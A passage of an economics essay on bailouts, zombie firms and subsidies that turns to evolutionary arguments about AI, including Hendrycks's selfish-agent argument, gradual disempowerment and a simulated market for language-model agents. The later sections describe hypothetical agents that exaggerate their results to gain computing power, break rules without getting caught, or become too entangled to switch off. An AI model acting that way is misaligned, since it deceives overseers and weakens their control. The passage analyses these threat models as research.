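### General Motors and Chrysler

The American government treated lenders more harshly when it rescued the carmakers General Motors (GM) and Chrysler in 2009. Car sales had collapsed in 2008, and both companies were running out of cash. After the Senate blocked a rescue bill that December, the Bush administration lent them $17.4 billion from a fund that Congress had created for the financial system. It required each company to present a plan for becoming profitable. In March 2009 the Obama administration rejected both plans and forced out GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner. It gave GM sixty days to produce a better plan and Chrysler thirty days to agree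 on a partnership with the Italian carmaker Fiat.

Both companies then went through bankruptcy with government money, each in about six weeks. In each case, a new company bought the plants, brands and contracts worth keeping, and the old one kept most of the debts.

| | Chrysler | General Motors |
|---|---|---|
| Old owners | Lost their stakes | Lost their stakes |
| Main lenders | Secured lenders received $2 billion of the $6.9 billion they were owed | Bondholders owed $27 billion received 10% of the new company and rights to buy more |
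| Health fund for retired workers | 55% of the new company | 17.5% |
| US government | 8% | 61% |
| Canadian governments | 2% | 12% |
| Fiat | 35%, after meeting agreed targets | None |
| US Treasury's outlay | $12.5 billion | $49.5 billion |
| US Treasury's loss | $1.3 billion | $10.5 billion |

GM and Chrysler kept most of their factories, models and workers. GM closed more than a dozen plants and dropped the Pontiac, Saturn and Hummer brands, and both companies dropped many of their dealers. The union accepted lower pay for new workers and gave up the right to strike for several years. The Treasury spent about $80 billion and lost about $9 billion, including the rescue of GM's former lending arm, on which the Treasury made a profit.

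Whether the money was well spent depends on what would have happened without it. A company in bankruptcy normally borrows from private lenders to keep operating, but in early 2009 nobody was likely to lend GM tens of billions of dollars. Without public money, GM would probably have stopped production and many of its suppliers would have failed. Ford's chief executive, Alan Mulally, supported the rescue of his competitors because Ford bought parts from the same suppliers. The Center for Automotive Research, which works closely with the industry, estimated that the rescue saved over 2.6 million jobs in 2009, but its estimate assumes that much of the industry would otherwise have shut down.

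The case for saving Chrysler was weaker. Steven Rattner, who led the government's car task force, writes in *Overhaul* (2010) that the president's advisers were almost evenly divided. Austan Goolsbee argued that if Chrysler closed, many of its customers would buy from GM and Ford instead, which would save jobs there. On that view, the rescue prevented the reallocation that market selection is supposed to produce.

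Critics also objected that GM's health fund did better than bondholders whose claims had the same legal rank, and attributed this to the union's political influence. Defenders replied that the new company could not build cars without its workers. If the critics were right, the rescue made firms' survival depend partly on political ties. But it gave lenders little reason to offer other carmakers cheap loans, because they had lost most of what Chrysler and GM owed them.

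Congress had already rescued Chrysler once, through a 1979 law that Block describes in detail. The government guaranteed up to $1.5 billion of loans, provided that workers, banks, suppliers and others contributed at least $1.43 billion. Chrysler repaid the loans seven years early, and the government made $311 million from its right to buy Chrysler shares. Block still counts this as a bailout, because taxpayers bore a risk that private lenders had refused. It is hard to say whether the first rescue made the second more likely, since Chrysler changed owners twice between them.

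### Overt and covert bailouts

Block defines a bailout as government help designed to keep a financially distressed firm or industry from failing. This purpose distinguishes bailouts from other subsidies, such as a tax credit for hiring young people, which is also available to firms that are doing well.

An overt bailout consists of direct payments, loans or loan guarantees, so its beneficiary is easy to identify. A covert bailout might be a special tax break, an exemption from regulations or protection from foreign competition. A 1981 tax rule, for instance, in effect let Chrysler sell tax deductions that it was making too little profit to use, and the company gained $68.3 million. That year Congress also gave steelmakers more time to comply with clean-air rules because their industry was in distress.

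The 2009 rescue of GM also had a covert part. Tax law normally limits how much a company's past losses can reduce its future taxes after it changes hands. The Treasury waived this limit for companies in which it had taken a stake, so the new GM kept deductions worth billions of dollars that do not appear in the Treasury's reported loss. In *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, Block expected indirect rescues to continue even if Congress abolished overt ones. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer have since applied the idea of indirect rescues to AI in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*.

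Some covert bailouts work by creating market power. Antitrust authorities may allow a merger that harms competition if one of the firms would otherwise fail, and the merged firm's customers then pay for the rescue through higher prices. A tariff also makes customers pay, but it affects selection differently from a guarantee to a single firm. It raises the price that every domestic producer can charge, so efficient producers keep their cost advantage over inefficient ones at home. But it also lowers the efficiency that all of them need to survive, so firms that foreign competition would have closed can stay in business while the tariff lasts.

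## Zombie firms kept alive by banks and subsidies

A bank can rescue a failing firm almost unnoticed by cutting its interest rate or lending it the money to pay the interest it already owes. A zombie firm is one that stays in business even though it persistently cannot cover its debt costs from its earnings. Zombie lending is lending on easy terms that keeps such a firm from default. Both terms became common through research on Japan, where share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s and many companies could no longer repay their banks.

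### Why a weak bank keeps lending

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a lender makes a second loan because that loan, taken alone, is profitable. A weak bank may keep lending even when it expects to lose the new money too, because admitting the loss on the old loan would use up its capital. A bank's capital is the value of its loans minus its debts, and regulators set a minimum for it.

A bank with little spare capital may ease the terms of a loan that the borrower cannot repay, because recognising the full loss would take it below the minimum capital ratio. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) describes this choice. A Japanese bank that classed a loan as "at risk" usually had to set aside 70% of its value, but if it eased the borrower's terms it could use a milder label and set aside 15% at most. Suppose a bank has made loans of 1,000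 and owes 910, so its capital is 90, or 9% of its loans, and the minimum is 8%. One borrower owes 30 and cannot pay. Classing the loan as at risk costs the bank 21 and cuts its capital ratio to about 7%. Easing the terms costs at most 4.5 and keeps the ratio at about 8.6%, so the bank eases the terms. A bank with capital of 200 could take the larger loss and stop lending to the borrower.

Japanese banks had other reasons to be lenient. They drew public criticism if they refused credit in a recession, and the government pressed them to lend more to small and medium-sized firms. Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that credit to poorly performing firms often increased between 1993 and 1999. A firm's main bank was more likely than other banks to lend to it when it was doing badly, particularly if the bank itself was weak or belonged to the same business group.

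A bank may also be betting that the borrower will recover. *Uncertainty Creates Zombie Firms* (Aretz, Campello and colleagues, 2025) shows how a government guarantee makes this bet attractive. Suppose a borrower owes 10 in interest and the guarantee ensures the bank gets at least 4. If the borrower is certain to earn 5, the bank gets 5. If the borrower has an even chance of earning 10 or nothing, the bank gets 10 or 4, which is 7 on average. The guarantee lets the bank gain from uncertainty, which lenders normally dislike and which is greatest in a recession.

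Strong banks also keep some loss-making customers. In *Credit Market Tightness and Zombie Firms*, Hamano, Schnattinger and colleagues (2026) model a market in which lenders and borrowers spend time and money finding each other, and a firm that does badly this year may do well next year. A bank may therefore tolerate a bad year to avoid searching for a new customer. As credit becomes more abundant relative to demand, customers get harder to replace, so zombies become more common. Once credit is very abundant, the owners of a loss-making firm would rather stop now and find another lender later, so zombies become rarer again. Hamano and colleagues found this pattern across 31 Japanese industries between 2000 and 2019.

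In all these accounts the lender lowers the exit threshold, by an amount that depends on the lender's circumstances as well as the firm's. Of two equally weak firms, one may survive while the other closes because the survivor borrowed from a weaker bank.

### How many firms are zombies

Banks and borrowers seldom admit that a loan is a rescue, so researchers have to infer it. Caballero and colleagues calculate the least interest each firm could plausibly pay, using the best rates available to any borrower, and call the firm a zombie if it pays less. Suppose a firm owes 100 in short-term loans and 100 in long-term loans. If the best short-term rate is 2% and the best long-term rate has averaged 3%, the firm should pay at least 5 a year. If it pays 4, its bank is probably subsidising it.

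Caballero and colleagues left profits out of the definition because they wanted to test whether zombies reduce an industry's profits and growth, and defining zombies by poor results would have assumed the answer. The method misses firms whose banks give them new loans at normal rates to repay old ones. When Hoshi checked it in 2006, it almost never mislabelled firms with excellent credit ratings as zombies, but it often missed companies on a published list of Japan's most indebted and troubled firms.

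Most later studies identify zombies by their interest cover, a firm's earnings divided by its interest bill. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts a firm as a zombie if its interest cover stays below 1 for three years in a row and it is at least ten years old. The age requirement leaves out start-ups, which often lose money while they grow. This definition can be applied using ordinary accounts, but the result depends on how a firm raises money. If two firms have the same earnings, one that borrowed to buy its premises may count as a zombie while one that sold shares to buy them may not.

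The count depends heavily on these choices. The table shows zombies' share of the assets of listed Japanese firms in 2002 under variants of the subsidised-interest method.

| Firms counted as zombies | Share of assets |
|---|---|
| Paid less than the minimum in 2002 | 15.0% |
| The same, leaving out firms with good-quality bonds (rated BBB or higher) | 10.7% |
| Paid less than the minimum three years in a row | 8.7% |
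| Paid less than the minimum, plus partial weight for firms up to 0.5 points above it | 21.4% |
| Partial weight for firms up to 0.75 points above the minimum, using each firm's highest score in three years | 28.2% |

If every firm counts equally, whatever its size, the first method gives a zombie share of about 30% instead of 15%. The variants produce different estimates of how many zombies Japan had, but nearly all of them rise and fall together, so they give a similar picture of when zombies spread.

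Estimates for France differ just as much. *Are there zombie firms in France?*, by Avouyi-Dovi, Bureau and colleagues, found that about 2.5% of small and medium-sized firms in 2014 were troubled but had very cheap loans. France Stratégie, a government policy institute, put zombies at 5.6% of mature firms in 2013 to 2015. Andler (2026), in *Zombie Firms and Productivity*, applied the OECD definition to tax records from 2009 to 2023 and found that zombies made up 3.7% of mature firms but employed 8% of the workers. Tax records make multinationals look weaker than they are because they report some of their profits in other countries. Correcting for this reduced zombies' share of employment in French multinationals from 14% to 10%.

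### What zombies did to Japanese industry

Caballero and colleagues followed 1,844 to 2,506 listed Japanese firms a year from 1981 to 2002. Until 1993, between 5% and 15% were zombies. After 1994 the figure was above 25% every year. Zombies' share of assets rose from 3% in 1981–1993 to 10% in 1996–2002 in manufacturing, and from 4% to 20% in construction. Manufacturers faced foreign competitors, so banks would have had to give them enormous subsidies to protect them, and foreign companies took over several of the troubled carmakers. Builders and shops had little foreign competition.

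Zombies can also harm healthy firms. Suppose demand for building work falls, and a region that could support ten builders can now support only eight. Normally the three weakest might close and one new firm with better methods might open. If banks keep all ten going, the builders compete for too little work, which holds prices down, and keep their workers, which holds wages up. The new builder then sees no profit in opening, and the better existing builders stop expanding. Caballero and colleagues call this congestion. In their model, the industry shrinks mainly because fewer new firms open, even though those firms would have been more productive than the ones the banks protect.

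Job losses rose in every sector in Japan in the late 1990s, but they rose least in the sectors where zombie firms had spread most, and those sectors also created fewer new jobs. Other researchers found that in many Japanese industries the firms that closed had been more productive than those that survived. The same had happened in Hungary in the 1970s. Closure seems to have weeded out weak firms better among small businesses, since Koji Sakai, Iichiro Uesugi and Tsutomu Watanabe found that small firms with poor results still paid higher interest and closed more often.

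Caballero and colleagues then tested whether healthy firms do worse in industries with more zombies. When zombies' share of an industry's assets rose by 10 percentage points, healthy firms' yearly investment fell by about 2.3% of their capital. Some of that fall might only reflect trouble in the industry. Relative to zombies in the same industry, healthy firms' investment fell by 0.9% of capital, which the researchers treated as the lowest plausible estimate of the damage. If zombies had stayed at their earlier level, the typical healthy wholesaler would have invested an extra 43% of its capital in total between 1993 and 2002, or 17% on the cautious estimate. Typical investment was 12% of capital a year. The effect on hiring was smaller and became statistically weak when they allowed for each firm's sales growth.

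In Japan, banks lowered the exit threshold for their own borrowers, and the resulting congestion weakened the link between performance and growth for other firms.

The OECD's *The Walking Dead?* compares member countries from 2003 to 2013 and finds that healthy firms invested and hired less in industries where zombies held more of the capital. In those industries, less capital moved to productive firms and young firms grew more slowly after entering. *Fear the walking dead* covers one member country that had made it much easier to close or restructure a firm. The most productive zombies there tended to restructure and the least productive to close, so some selection remained. But zombies closed only at much lower levels of productivity than healthy firms did.

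### Whether healthy firms really suffer

*Identifying the Real Effects of Zombie Lending* (Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini, 2020) showed that an ordinary recession can produce the statistical pattern used as evidence that zombies harm healthy firms, even if they do no harm.

Suppose firms' performance follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and every firm below 3 is a zombie. About 2% of firms are then zombies. The healthy firms average 5.1 and the zombies 2.6, a gap of about 2.4. A recession then takes one point off every firm. Now 16% are zombies, the healthy firms average 4.3 and the zombies 2.5, and the gap has shrunk to 1.8. Researchers usually take a rise in zombies and a narrower gap as a sign that zombies harm healthy firms. Here the gap shrank only because the weakest healthy firms fell below 3 and became the strongest zombies. This raised both groups'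 averages above what they would otherwise have been, but it raised the zombies' average much more because there had been so few of them.

Most studies control for changes that affect a whole industry in a given year. This removes the one-point fall but leaves the change in the gap. The direction of the error depends on how firms' growth rates are distributed. Some distributions would widen the gap, but Schivardi and colleagues think a false sign of harm is most likely, because real growth rates look more like a bell curve.

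The Japanese study is less exposed to this problem than studies that define zombies by their earnings, but it is still exposed because banks mostly give cheap credit to firms that are doing badly. One of its results is hard to explain as a statistical accident. The productivity gap between healthy firms and zombies widened as zombies spread, as the congestion model predicts, whereas it would have narrowed in the bell-curve example. But this result disappeared when Caballero and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between individual firms, while the results for investment and hiring remained.

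To isolate the effect of zombies, researchers need something that changes their number without otherwise affecting healthy firms. In a study of American listed companies, Aretz and colleagues used outside sources of uncertainty that make lenders more inclined to gamble on a weak borrower's recovery. Healthy firms opened fewer establishments when they expected more of their rivals to become zombies. A large rise in that threat (one standard deviation) lowered the yearly rate of openings by one percentage point, from an average of 15%. Healthy firms also closed fewer establishments, since a firm that is unsure how many rivals will survive has reason to wait. Fewer openings and closures meant that resources moved less, which weakened selection. However, healthy firms innovated more, perhaps to escape competition with rivals that could sell at a loss. The effects appeared only in industries with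 low markups.

Other studies find much less harm. In *Credit Misallocation* (2017), Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini reported that weak banks lent more to zombies during the European financial crisis, but that this "hardly hurts healthy firms". Andler found little sign that zombies slowed the average growth of healthy French firms. Andler also found some evidence that workers moved less towards productive firms in industries with more zombies, but no clear effect on the movement of capital.

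Andler's evidence on entry and exit is somewhat stronger. French industries with more zombies had fewer bankruptcies, and fewer of their low-productivity firms closed. Fewer new firms opened too, though this result became inconclusive when Andler controlled for both industry and year differences. The French data therefore mostly show that firms could survive at lower productivity, with only faint evidence of a weaker link between performance and growth.

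The pandemic temporarily lowered that threshold further. Zombies normally go bankrupt more often than other firms, but this gap shrank sharply in 2020 and had not fully returned by 2023. Their share of employment among mature firms peaked at 9% in 2022 and fell back to 8% in 2023. French support may have been better targeted than it looked. According to the simulations in *Zombification of the economy?* (2024), it helped sound firms that were short of cash and did not go disproportionately to less productive firms.

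### Zombies that recover

If many zombie firms recover, some of the lending that keeps them alive is ordinary patience. Hamano and colleagues cite Carreira and colleagues (2022) and Fukuda and Nakamura (2011), who found that a substantial fraction of firms classed as zombies later recovered. Hamano and colleagues estimate that in Japan, a firm's labour productivity in one year only weakly predicts its productivity in the next. A firm 10% below the norm would on average be only about 2% below it a year later. This is hard to reconcile with the lasting productivity gaps that Bottazzi and colleagues found in France and Italy, unless the Japanese figure describes swings around each firm's own usual level.

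The French figures also suggest that many zombies recover. Andler found that a zombie has an 81% chance of still being one a year later. If that chance stayed constant, about 47% would have lost the label after three years. France Stratégie found that 22% of zombies failed within three years, which leaves roughly a quarter that recovered, merged with another firm or closed without going bankrupt. This calculation is rough because the two studies cover different periods. France Stratégie also found that the most troubled zombies went bankrupt, more than half of them within about two years of becoming zombies.

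Zombies in Asia seem to last much longer. *Zombie firms in emerging Asia* (Hofmann, Liu and Shim, 2026), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, covers ten economies including China, India and Korea. Each year 93% to 95% of zombies remained zombies. Part of this persistence comes from the paper's definition, under which a zombie loses the label only after earning enough to cover its interest for three years in a row. A firm that recovers this year therefore still counts as a zombie next year.

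Even so, zombies' share of firms in the region rose from 11% to 17% between 2008 and 2021, and their share of debt rose from 9% to 20%. Hofmann and colleagues attribute their survival mainly to weakly capitalised banks. Zombies relied on banks for more of their borrowing than similar healthy firms did, and their banks had more bad loans. Hofmann and colleagues estimate that the spread of zombies reduced the region's growth and inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year. They also estimate a loss of about 0.4 points in advanced economies over the medium term, which they trace to trade in parts and materials. Asian zombies may therefore push down the prices that firms elsewhere face.

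These Asian figures mostly show a lower exit threshold. Hofmann and colleagues also report that zombies crowd out healthy firms, but they define zombies by earnings, so Schivardi and colleagues' objection is relevant to that result.

### Making it easier to fail

Giving weak banks more capital removes one reason for zombie lending, if the amount is large enough. Japan's government put money into its banks in the late 1990s, but Caballero and colleagues judge that it was too little to stop the banks from propping up bad borrowers. The *Financial Times* reported in 2001 that nearly half of the public money had gone to troubled construction companies in the form of cancelled debts. Hamano and colleagues found that the number of zombies fell after the injections only in industries where credit was abundant. Their explanation is that owners there could give up a loss-making firm because they expected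 to find a new lender later.

Bankruptcy law also matters because a lender has more reason to end a bad loan if it can recover its money quickly. Nilsson Hakkala and Kumar (2026), in *Zombies, Insolvency Reform, and Misallocation of Capital*, published by the Asian Development Bank, studied reforms in 22 economies between 2003 and 2024. After effective reforms, lenders recovered more and cases ended sooner. Zombies borrowed less and paid higher interest, while firms that had been short of credit could borrow more. Nilsson Hakkala and Kumar estimate that the better distribution of capital raised productivity by 3.5% over five years.

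Most of that gain came from moving capital between firms, so the reforms seem to have strengthened the link between performance and growth as well as raising the exit threshold. Closing firms may not be the main benefit. According to the OECD's *Insolvency regimes, zombie firms and capital reallocation*, laws that make restructuring easier and failure less ruinous for entrepreneurs may reduce the capital tied up in zombies, partly because weak firms reorganise. Unlike Hungary's 1992 law, which compelled firms to file for bankruptcy, these reforms make it easier for lenders and owners to act on what they already know about a firm.

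### Subsidies to Chinese manufacturers

Government subsidies can keep zombie firms alive even where banks are not weak. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do government subsidies lead to TFP losses?*, examined Chinese listed firms from 2007 to 2022. Subsidies lowered the exit threshold, making unproductive firms less likely to close and more likely to become zombies. They also reduced overall productivity, partly by creating zombies, and this effect was strongest in industries with many state-owned firms. Subsidies were more likely to create zombies in central and western China, but each zombie did more harm in the east, where competition is stronger.

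Subsidies also affect firms that are not close to closing. Like a guarantee to a large bank, a subsidy lets a firm undercut a more efficient rival, and so redirects selection toward subsidized firms. Gao (2025), in *Zombie firms, state subsidies and aggregate productivity*, found that zombies in Chinese manufacturing were larger and less productive than other firms and received higher rates of subsidy, although the difference in rates depends partly on how one defines a zombie. Gao then used a model to compare making it easier for zombies to close with making subsidy rates more equal across firms. Both policies reduced the number of zombies, but the second raised productivity more. In this model, redirected selection among surviving firms reduces productivity more than keeping weak firms open does.

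The strongest argument for such support concerns whole sectors. *Preferential Credit Policy with Sectoral Markup Heterogeneity* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses tax survey data on Chinese manufacturers from 2009 to 2020 to show that the state directs more cheap credit to sectors with high markups, and that sectors with more cheap credit have more zombies. But a sector with high markups produces too little, for the same reason as in Baqaee and Farhi's work on American firms, so expanding it makes the economy more productive. In the paper's model, cheap credit recovers about half of the productivity that the economy loses because markups differ between sectors. The gain remains substantial when firms can enter and leave, even though the credit then lets less productive firms open and stay open.

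This policy directs growth towards sectors that officials expect to be profitable, but it also lowers the exit threshold within those sectors, so customers and lenders weed out fewer weak firms. The estimated gain comes from a model in which every firm in a sector gets the same subsidy. If subsidy rates differ as much between firms as Gao's results suggest, some of the money would go to the wrong firms in the right sectors, and the gain would be smaller.

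## Where evolutionary arguments about AI rely on market selection

According to several arguments about AI, competition will decide which AI systems spread and how much control people keep over them, but the arguments differ about what competition acts on. Bailouts, monopolies and lenient banks protect companies, so they weaken an argument only where it depends on companies losing customers or closing.

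### Companies, models and uses of AI

Selection can act on AI at three levels, and it may be strong at one and weak at another.

| What competes | How it can lose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | They go bankrupt, sell up or lose market share | Customers, lenders, investors and governments |
| AI models | Developers withdraw them and build on other designs | Developers, and users who choose between models |
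| Uses of AI inside a company | Managers switch a system off or give the task back to people | Managers and staff |

Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer. Microsoft's monopoly helped the browser because some websites required it and users could not remove it. The browser still lost users as it became slow, insecure and incompatible with many sites, and Microsoft released the last version in 2022. The company now promotes Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Market power probably delayed the end of Internet Explorer, but Microsoft itself was never in danger.

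The same is true of his main historical evidence that competition has already made AI less safe. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by following rules that people could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and large language models have since picked up abilities that their developers did not foresee. Developers gave up the transparent designs because the newer ones performed better, and this change did not depend on IBM going bankrupt.

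A company that cannot fail may still select strongly among its own models. Suppose a developer trains ten variants of a model every quarter, keeps the one users like best, and trains the next ten from it. If the variants' popularity follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If each new set is centered on the previous winner and varies as much as the first, popularity rises by about six standard deviations in a year, even if the developer has no rivals.

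A 2026 paper, whose abstract is reprinted on the Living Library website, describes two ways AI could evolve. In the "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection comes from the open environment in which AI systems operate. Neither scenario requires any company to fail. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that the paper overstates how close AI is to a dangerous form of evolution. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) maintains that even the breeder scenario can go wrong, because developers have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic fault.

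### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks calls an AI agent selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

1. Many AI agents will exist, and they will differ in their goals and abilities.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or learn from existing systems.
3. Companies and countries that refuse to hand decisions to AI will lose out to those that agree.
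4. Among the agents in use, the less scrupulous will do better and spread.
5. Once such agents are more intelligent than people, people will be unable to control them.

The first two steps supply variation and inheritance, two of Lewontin's three conditions. The third step, that companies or countries that hold out will shrink or disappear, requires selection among them. The fourth requires someone to choose agents by their results. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it should earn more for its owner, and a monopolist who wants money might choose it too.

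Hendrycks also tells an optimistic story, which he considers highly improbable. A fictional laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that other companies don't bother to develop their own. It dominates AI as Google dominates search, and its trustworthy researchers decide what AI agents are like. Market power frees the laboratory from selection. It could use the slack for safety testing or for anything else, so the happy ending depends on the researchers' character.

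If selection among companies is weak, the third step becomes a prediction about what managers will choose. A protected company can use its rent to keep paying human reviewers. Hendrycks accepts that natural selection depends on competition and says that unprecedented coordination could prevent it. Market power or a generous sponsor could weaken it without coordination.

Shelter from competition might strengthen other parts of his argument. He expects agents to spread partly by appearing useful and partly by becoming so entangled in daily operations that switching them off is inconvenient. A company losing money has a strong reason to check whether its AI system works, and to remove it if it doesn't. A sheltered company can leave the system running, much as the Minnesota iron mines kept their costly work rules. This weakens selection for usefulness, so agents that are merely hard to remove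 do better than they would in a struggling firm.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI system plotting against them. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because they need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will replace people with it, and will then have less reason to give people what they want. Companies can also use their new wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which makes the change harder to resist.

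This argument relies on selection to explain why companies and governments would replace people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist will eventually be displaced by those who don't. A company that insists on strict human oversight may become uncompetitive, and a country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind its rivals.

Other pressures on their list do not depend on that threat. Developers can copy an AI system for the cost of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for their staff but face few equivalent costs for AI. Companies also have less reason to train people for tasks they expect to automate, and people have less reason to learn them. These pressures would give even a profit-seeking monopolist a reason to replace people, because lower costs raise its profit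 too. Without selection among companies, people might still lose most of their economic role, but a company that wanted to keep employing people could do so.

How quickly companies that keep people in charge disappear depends on the strength of selection. If companies run largely by AI are 50% more productive and each kind starts with half the market, the replicator equation with a selection strength of 0.5 a year predicts that the companies that keep people in charge will fall to a tenth of the market in about 11 years. With a selection strength of 0.05, which may be closer to the truth in much of manufacturing, this takes almost 110 years. In that time, laws, tastes and technology would change enough to make the prediction almost worthless.

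Shelter from competition also weakens one of the ways people influence companies. Kulveit and colleagues mention boycotts, strikes and buying according to one's values, which work because a company needs customers and workers. They note that states funded by oil revenue rather than taxes can ignore their citizens more easily. A company funded by a sponsor can ignore its customers more easily too. So a subsidy may remove both the pressure to replace people with AI and the customers' means of objecting. Which effect matters more depends on what the sponsor wants.

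The scenario might even need some protection from market competition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress in AI is expensive, and someone else has to fund it if customers do not.

### Markets as ecological scaffolding

In ecological scaffolding, the environment makes groups evolve as units before they have any way of reproducing. Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, illustrates this with a pond where reeds stand some distance apart. Single bacteria settle on the reeds and grow into mats at the surface, where oxygen is plentiful. A mat eventually becomes too heavy and collapses, and cells from a surviving mat start a new one on the empty reed. The new mat resembles the one its cells came from. Because mats vary,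 die and leave similar descendants, selection acts on whole mats, and cells that build a short-lived mat tend to die out with it.

Rainey also reports an experiment with 60 small communities of bacteria, each starting with equal numbers of red-glowing and green-glowing cells. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded 30 communities and started two new ones from each of the others. Green cells grew faster than red ones. When the researchers chose the survivors at random, green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mixture, mixed communities lasted. Half the communities died in each round in both cases, but death depended on the mixture only in the second.

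Rainey does not discuss firms, but he suggests that laws, politics and culture can also act as scaffolds. On this analogy, a company is a community, its staff and AI agents are the cells, and the market decides which communities continue. Some practices spread inside a company because they benefit the people or agents that follow them. For example, an agent may exaggerate its results to win more computing power. If exaggeration makes companies fail, market selection works against it, as the researchers' choice worked against the green cells.

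Here competition among companies protects people from selfish agents, which is the opposite of its role in Hendrycks's argument. Hendrycks considers group selection but doubts it would help, because he expects groups of AI agents alone to outcompete mixed groups once people add nothing. His objection is about which companies would win. Shelter from failure removes the protection earlier, because a company that cannot fail has no outside check on what spreads inside it.

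Slow selection may not be a disadvantage here. In the mathematical model behind the scaffolding idea, fast-growing cells always beat slow ones within a group. If groups renew while food is still plentiful, groups of fast growers also do better than groups of slow ones. If they renew after the food has run out, groups of slower cells have more survivors and leave more descendants. By analogy, investors who judge a company after ten years might reward restraint more than investors who judge it every quarter, provided they are willing to let it fail.

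The last stage of the argument is that the group itself adapts. *Individuality Through Ecology* (2024) calls this endogenisation, in which groups become able to persist without the scaffold, as when cells evolve a material that holds them together. A company would do the equivalent if it developed internal controls that worked even when no competitor threatened it. Rainey thinks the chance of this is negligible for groups of people, because individuals gain by breaking costly rules that nobody outside enforces. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, by Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, identifies the stability of group traits as a difficulty for the scaffolding account. If companies are similar, good habits imposed by competition may fade once somebody guarantees the companies' survival.

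Rainey thinks a lasting union of people and AI devices is much more likely. A law requiring parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's devices would be enough to start it, with no market involved.

### A simulated market for arithmetic

Most of this debate is theoretical, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which language models could go bankrupt. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each round, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

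Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. The model then rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a new agent with the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units took the empty place. A third condition had no money, and two randomly chosen agents left each round. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

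| | Fines for wrong answers | Charges for length | No market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The changes without a market were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewriting a prompt may by itself make agents more thorough. Compared with having no market, fines raised accuracy substantially, while charges sharply reduced both accuracy and length. The prompts that survived under charges told agents to show no reasoning and write nothing. That market did not reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote less made more mistakes (accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.82), so selection for brevity also reduced accuracy.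 Selection on political connections can lower productivity in the same way.

The agents never learned the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned this. Pilgrim and colleagues note that cheap, useless agents look much like the selfish ones Hendrycks describes. The result supports the part of his argument about which agents spread.

The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues gives much weaker support to the part of the argument about companies. In the experiment, a seller and its prompt survive or disappear together, whereas a real company can drop a prompt and stay in business. Agents do not trade, set prices or communicate, and Pilgrim and colleagues say that their market rules are not realistic. They also used a single model and adjusted some settings in a pilot. Customers in the second market pay even for wrong answers, so that market best fits work that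 buyers cannot or do not check.

Existing agents also face a hard exit threshold, since nobody lends to one that is about to fail. An agent in the second market breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, but the average in the last round was 160, a loss of 60 per round. The market still always had twenty sellers because each newcomer started with 1,000 units that did not come from customers. An experiment in which a sponsor refilled some agents' balances would show directly how protection from failure affects selection.

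### Imitation without exit

Hendrycks and Kulveit could reply that hardly any company needs to fail for their arguments to hold. Hendrycks expects companies with weaker designs to copy stronger ones. Managers can also see where a competitor's cheaper methods will lead, and may hand work to AI years before their companies would have gone bankrupt. In the Price equation, this change would appear as learning within firms, and the covariance between performance and growth could be close to zero.

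The evidence on ordinary firms supports this reply. In both the concrete plants and the iron mines, competition worked mostly by changing those that stayed open.

But the mines improved only once foreign ore threatened to close them. Fear drives firms to imitate others only when the threat of closure is credible, and relaxed selection removes that threat along with the closures. Foresight does not restore the pressure, because managers who expect a rescue plan around it, as Hungarian managers did when they courted the ministry.

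Managers sheltered from market pressure need not copy rivals that adopt AI, although they may want to. They might adopt it for profit, for prestige or because their engineers find it interesting. They might also protect their staff, as Bertrand and Mullainathan's disputed findings on takeover laws suggest. In that case, shelter would slow the replacement of people but not necessarily the development of more capable models, which the managers and their sponsors may enjoy funding.

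### Too few companies, many generations of AI

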